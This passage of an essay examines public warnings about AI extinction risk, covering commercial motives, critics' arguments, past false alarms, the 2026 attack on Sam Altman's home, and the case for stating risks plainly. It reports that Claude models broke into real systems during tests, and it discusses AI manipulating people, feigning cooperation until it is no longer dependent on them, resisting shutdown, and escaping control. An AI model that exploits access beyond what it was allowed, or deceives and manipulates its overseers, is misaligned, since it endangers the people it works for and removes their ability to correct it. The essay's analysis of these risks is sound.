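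Warnings could also lead to rules that favour large companies. Suppose a law required safety tests costing $20 million. A company with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on the tests, while a company with $50 million would spend 40%. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to President Trump accuse the AI safety movement of promoting regulation that will favour Anthropic, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some of the movement's biggest donors were early investors in Anthropic, which gives the accusation some basis. By contrast, Daniel Kokotajlo, who supports the warnings, sees a real risk that people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies" and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them much.

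A commercial motive explains some warnings better than others. Altman and Amodei had products to sell when they signed the 2023 statement, but Hinton and Coxon gave up their jobs, and MIRI wants to shut down the whole line of work. Companies have also paid for attacks on "doomers", which would be strange if talk of doom helped all of them. The warnings haven't made AI popular, either. In an NBC News poll reported by Angelo (2026), in *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better*, 26% of American voters had a positive view of AI and 46% had a negative one. But investors and corporate buyers may react differently, and they matter more to these companies than voters do.

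A speaker's interests are a reason to check a claim, but they don't determine whether it is true. A roofer who says the roof is about to fall in may be right, even if he hopes to be paid for fixing it. One useful check on sincerity is whether the speaker supports measures that go against their own interests. A chief executive gives little evidence of sincerity by asking for licences that rivals can't afford, and more by accepting a limit on their own company's best models.

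### No mechanism and nothing to do

Critics complained that the one-sentence 2023 statement didn't explain how AI would cause extinction or what anyone should do about it. The objection returned in September 2026. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous" and recommends a reply by Gary Marcus, a psychologist who thinks the current approach to AI will never succeed. According to the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026), debate over the scenarios had grown more heated by then because several company heads had endorsed slowing down.

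Richards and colleagues made the most careful case that warnings of extinction should explain how AI would cause it. They wrote that one species has wiped out another by competing for resources, by hunting or by changing the environment, and they didn't think AI could do any of these to humans by itself. AI gets its energy, chips and repairs from people, so they argued that a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive until it could do without them. Before then, someone would have to automate mining, shipping, power stations, chip factories and the building of data centres. Each step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could see the danger growing and intervene.

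This is a strong argument against sudden extinction by the AI of 2023 or 2026, but a weaker reason to wait. A checkpoint helps only if someone is willing to stop there, and competition discourages stopping. An AI that needed people could also cooperate until it no longer needed them. Richards and colleagues considered that it might manipulate people into building what it needed. They suggested training the public to resist, as companies train staff to spot phishing emails, but some people who have had that training still fall for phishing.

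Defenders of the warnings often reply with a comparison to chess. A novice can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without knowing which moves will do it, so people might reasonably expect to lose to a superintelligence without being able to describe how. The comparison shows that the claim can be reasonable without that detail. But it assumes that a superintelligence would be working against people, and that intelligence counts for as much in the world, where plans can require physical work such as building factories, as it does in chess. Both assumptions need their own arguments, which a one-sentence statement can't supply.

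Most members of the public who rejected the 2023 statement didn't ask how AI could cause extinction. Rethink Priorities found that, apart from those who thought other problems were more important, 23.4% said AI wouldn't cause extinction, 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet, and 8.8% thought people would always control it. Only two respondents objected that AI has no body. Explaining how AI could hurt people might persuade some of those who said it wouldn't cause extinction, but those who said it wasn't a threat yet would need a reason to prepare early.

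Computer security experts had a practical answer to the question of what to do. In September 2026, for *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, Hall asked some of them about Coxon's and Evan Hubinger's warnings. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, said the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". If the immediate danger is that AI agents get into systems they shouldn't, better security may be the easiest place to start. Dinaburg declined to predict the future, and said aligning AI looked much harder than his own work.

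Anthropic's explanations of its incidents show why the two problems are hard to separate. In July, the company disclosed that its Claude models had broken into real systems three times during tests that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. It mainly blamed operational failures. In September, after finding a fourth case, it put more weight on the models' recklessness and biased reasoning. The break-ins would have been prevented either by disconnecting the tests from the internet or by using models that didn't try to exploit the connection.

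More than 100 organizations, including Anthropic and Trail of Bits, had signed an open letter from OpenAI in August calling for collective action on cyberdefence. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another signatory, was less sure that familiar methods would be enough. Those methods were designed to stop human attackers, who have to sleep, and she thought 10,000 AI agents working together would eventually find a way in.

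Better security is worth having whether or not Hubinger's estimate is right, so it is easier to agree on than a halt. But better security would do little about an AI that its owners had deliberately put in charge of something important, or about people who willingly handed over their affairs, because neither case involves a break-in.

### False alarms

One objection to dramatic warnings about AI is that people have often feared new technology and the world has survived. *On AI Doom* reviews the record and finds fewer extinction warnings than this objection suggests.

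| Alarm | What happened |
|---|---|
| The first atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere | Physicists calculated that it wouldn't, and mostly stopped worrying |
| Nuclear war | It hasn't happened, after decades of diplomacy and some near misses |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists paused their work, then resumed within about a year under safety rules |
| The "millennium bug" in computers, 2000 | Little went wrong, after repairs costing an estimated $300–600 billion |
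| Black holes from the Large Hadron Collider | Members of the public panicked, but experts were never seriously worried |

Nuclear weapons are the only other technology that has worried many experts for a long time. With so few comparable cases, the record of past warnings is weak evidence that the present warnings about AI are false. The record is also biased, because if an extinction warning had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

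Some of these alarms look false because people acted on them. Much of the public came to see the millennium bug as a hoax, although many systems would have failed without the repairs. A successful campaign against AI risk could also leave its supporters looking foolish because nothing happened.

Separately, even an accurate forecaster can lose credibility. Someone who warned of ten unrelated dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, would have a 35% chance of seeing none of them happen. Listeners might then reasonably stop paying attention, even though every estimate had been correct. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, already complains of "extreme things that are going to happen" that "haven't come to fruition".

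Campaigners can limit the damage by giving a probability and a date, and by predicting smaller events that people can check along the way. Nobody would survive to see a prediction of extinction confirmed, but someone who correctly predicts that AI agents will break out of their test environments within two years earns some trust for the larger claim.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Less than an hour later, a man struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and, according to security staff, said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, and prosecutors charged him with both attacks. *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*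 (WYSU, 2026) reports that he was carrying kerosene and a document that discussed "our impending extinction". According to Local News Matters, the document was titled "Your Last Warning", advocated killing the heads of AI companies, and listed names and addresses.

If the document is his, it is good evidence that he had extinction in mind. A Substack account in his name had also posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This evidence doesn't establish that warnings of extinction caused the attack. He has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder, and at a hearing in July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis during the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since a person in a psychotic state may fixate on whatever frightening idea they encounter. No court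 had tested either explanation by then.

Lehane connected the attack to "doomers", who he said have "a very, very negative and dark view of humanity". He said their ideas "do have consequences". Altman at first seemed more troubled by a critical profile in the *New Yorker* published days earlier. He was thinking that he had "underestimated the power of words and narratives", according to Mother Jones (2026). He also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified, and asked everyone to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

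Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes a newsletter against AI panic, made the argument more carefully. She told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, that apocalyptic talk can radicalize young, anxious followers who are looking for a purpose, "even without explicit calls for violence". She also pointed to an earlier case, in November 2025, when OpenAI told staff to shelter in place after callers told police that a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI was threatening to murder people at the company's offices.

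The advocacy site Garry's List describes how dramatic warnings might radicalize people. Stop AI had said its protests were meant to slow OpenAI's "attempted murder of everyone". A reader who takes this literally may conclude that killing a company's head is self-defence.

The campaigners condemned the attack. PauseAI said that the suspect had never had a role in the group, but had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. According to Stop AI, he asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, was told yes, and stopped posting. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thought the attack made peaceful organizing more important, because it gives people "something other than violence to do". Covarrubias, another safety advocate, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was wrong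 to blame the AI safety community. But Covarrubias also said that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, so preventing radicalization takes continuing work.

Violence against the AI industry also has other sources. About a week before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 bullets into the house of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data centre, and left a sign reading "no data centers". In *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, Combs (2026) reports that the industry's own talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can make people desperate. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that the Luddites turned to violence after nobody listened to them. He advised engaging with groups that oppose AI and warned against confusing those that want regulation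 with those that want to destroy technology.

In April, Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) reported no clear trend in AI-related violence. By July, Ellis, Elinson and Li (2026) were reporting in *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* that violent threats against AI companies were rising. One man allegedly threatened the children of Anthropic's staff over what he called a theft, not over extinction.

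Nobody can say how many of these people would have been peaceful if they had never heard that AI might kill everyone. But even an extremely rare effect could matter. If one person in 20 million turned violent after hearing a message, a message that reached 100 million people would produce five attackers. The same is true of warnings about jobs or electricity bills, so this risk doesn't justify silence about extinction in particular. Anyone giving such warnings still has reason to avoid calling a company's staff murderers, to moderate forums, and to explain why an attack wouldn't work. Altman's death, for example, would leave OpenAI's models, staff and competitors in place, and would make it harder for people who want a law to be heard.

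Despair is probably far more common than violence, though it doesn't show up in police records. Sizemore's remark applies to despair too, since frightened people are likely better off when they have something useful to do.

### The case for saying it plainly

A speaker who expects AI to kill most people, but says in public only that it raises "serious challenges", gives listeners a false idea of the speaker's view. Listeners can't weigh or dispute a view they haven't heard, and if they learn of it later, they have reason to distrust what they hear next.

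Softening a warning can also lead to deaths if the danger is real. *On AI Doom* cites a speech by the head of the World Health Organization on 26 February 2020. He noted that there were fewer than 3,000 cases of the new coronavirus outside China, and he declined to call the outbreak a pandemic because the word might cause unjustified fear and stigma. Critics of AI warnings have a similar worry about frightening language. He didn't mention how fast the cases were growing. If cases double every three days, 3,000 become about three million in a month. Two months after the speech, more than 200,000 people had died. The example is one-sided, since calm was justified in other cases, such as the fears about the Large Hadron Collider.

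Governments also prepare for the danger they have in mind. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, the United States had 12 million usable N95 masks against an estimated need of 3.5 billion. Officials running the national stockpile had asked mostly for anthrax and smallpox vaccines, partly because their director remembered the anthrax attacks of 2001. Similarly, a legislature that hears only about "AI harms" may pass a good law on labelling fake videos but nothing on how to contain a system that resists shutdown. Naming a danger is not enough to make anyone prepare for it, though, since experts had warned plainly about pandemics for decades before 2020.

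Short statements can mislead even in plain words. Morris notes that some people who signed the 2023 statement may have meant only that the risk was above zero, perhaps over a very long time, while headlines implied that extinction might be near. To be understood, a speaker has to say how likely the outcome is, by when, and how many experts disagree.

A campaigner can be honest without being as frightening as possible. A doctor giving a cancer diagnosis uses the word "cancer", gives the odds and explains the treatment, but doesn't describe the worst deaths on the ward. Speaking plainly also means not choosing the word "extinction" for the attention it gets. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% and the chance that people survive but permanently lose control at 30% ought to give both figures, because a policy that prevented extinction could do nothing to prevent the more likely loss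 of control.
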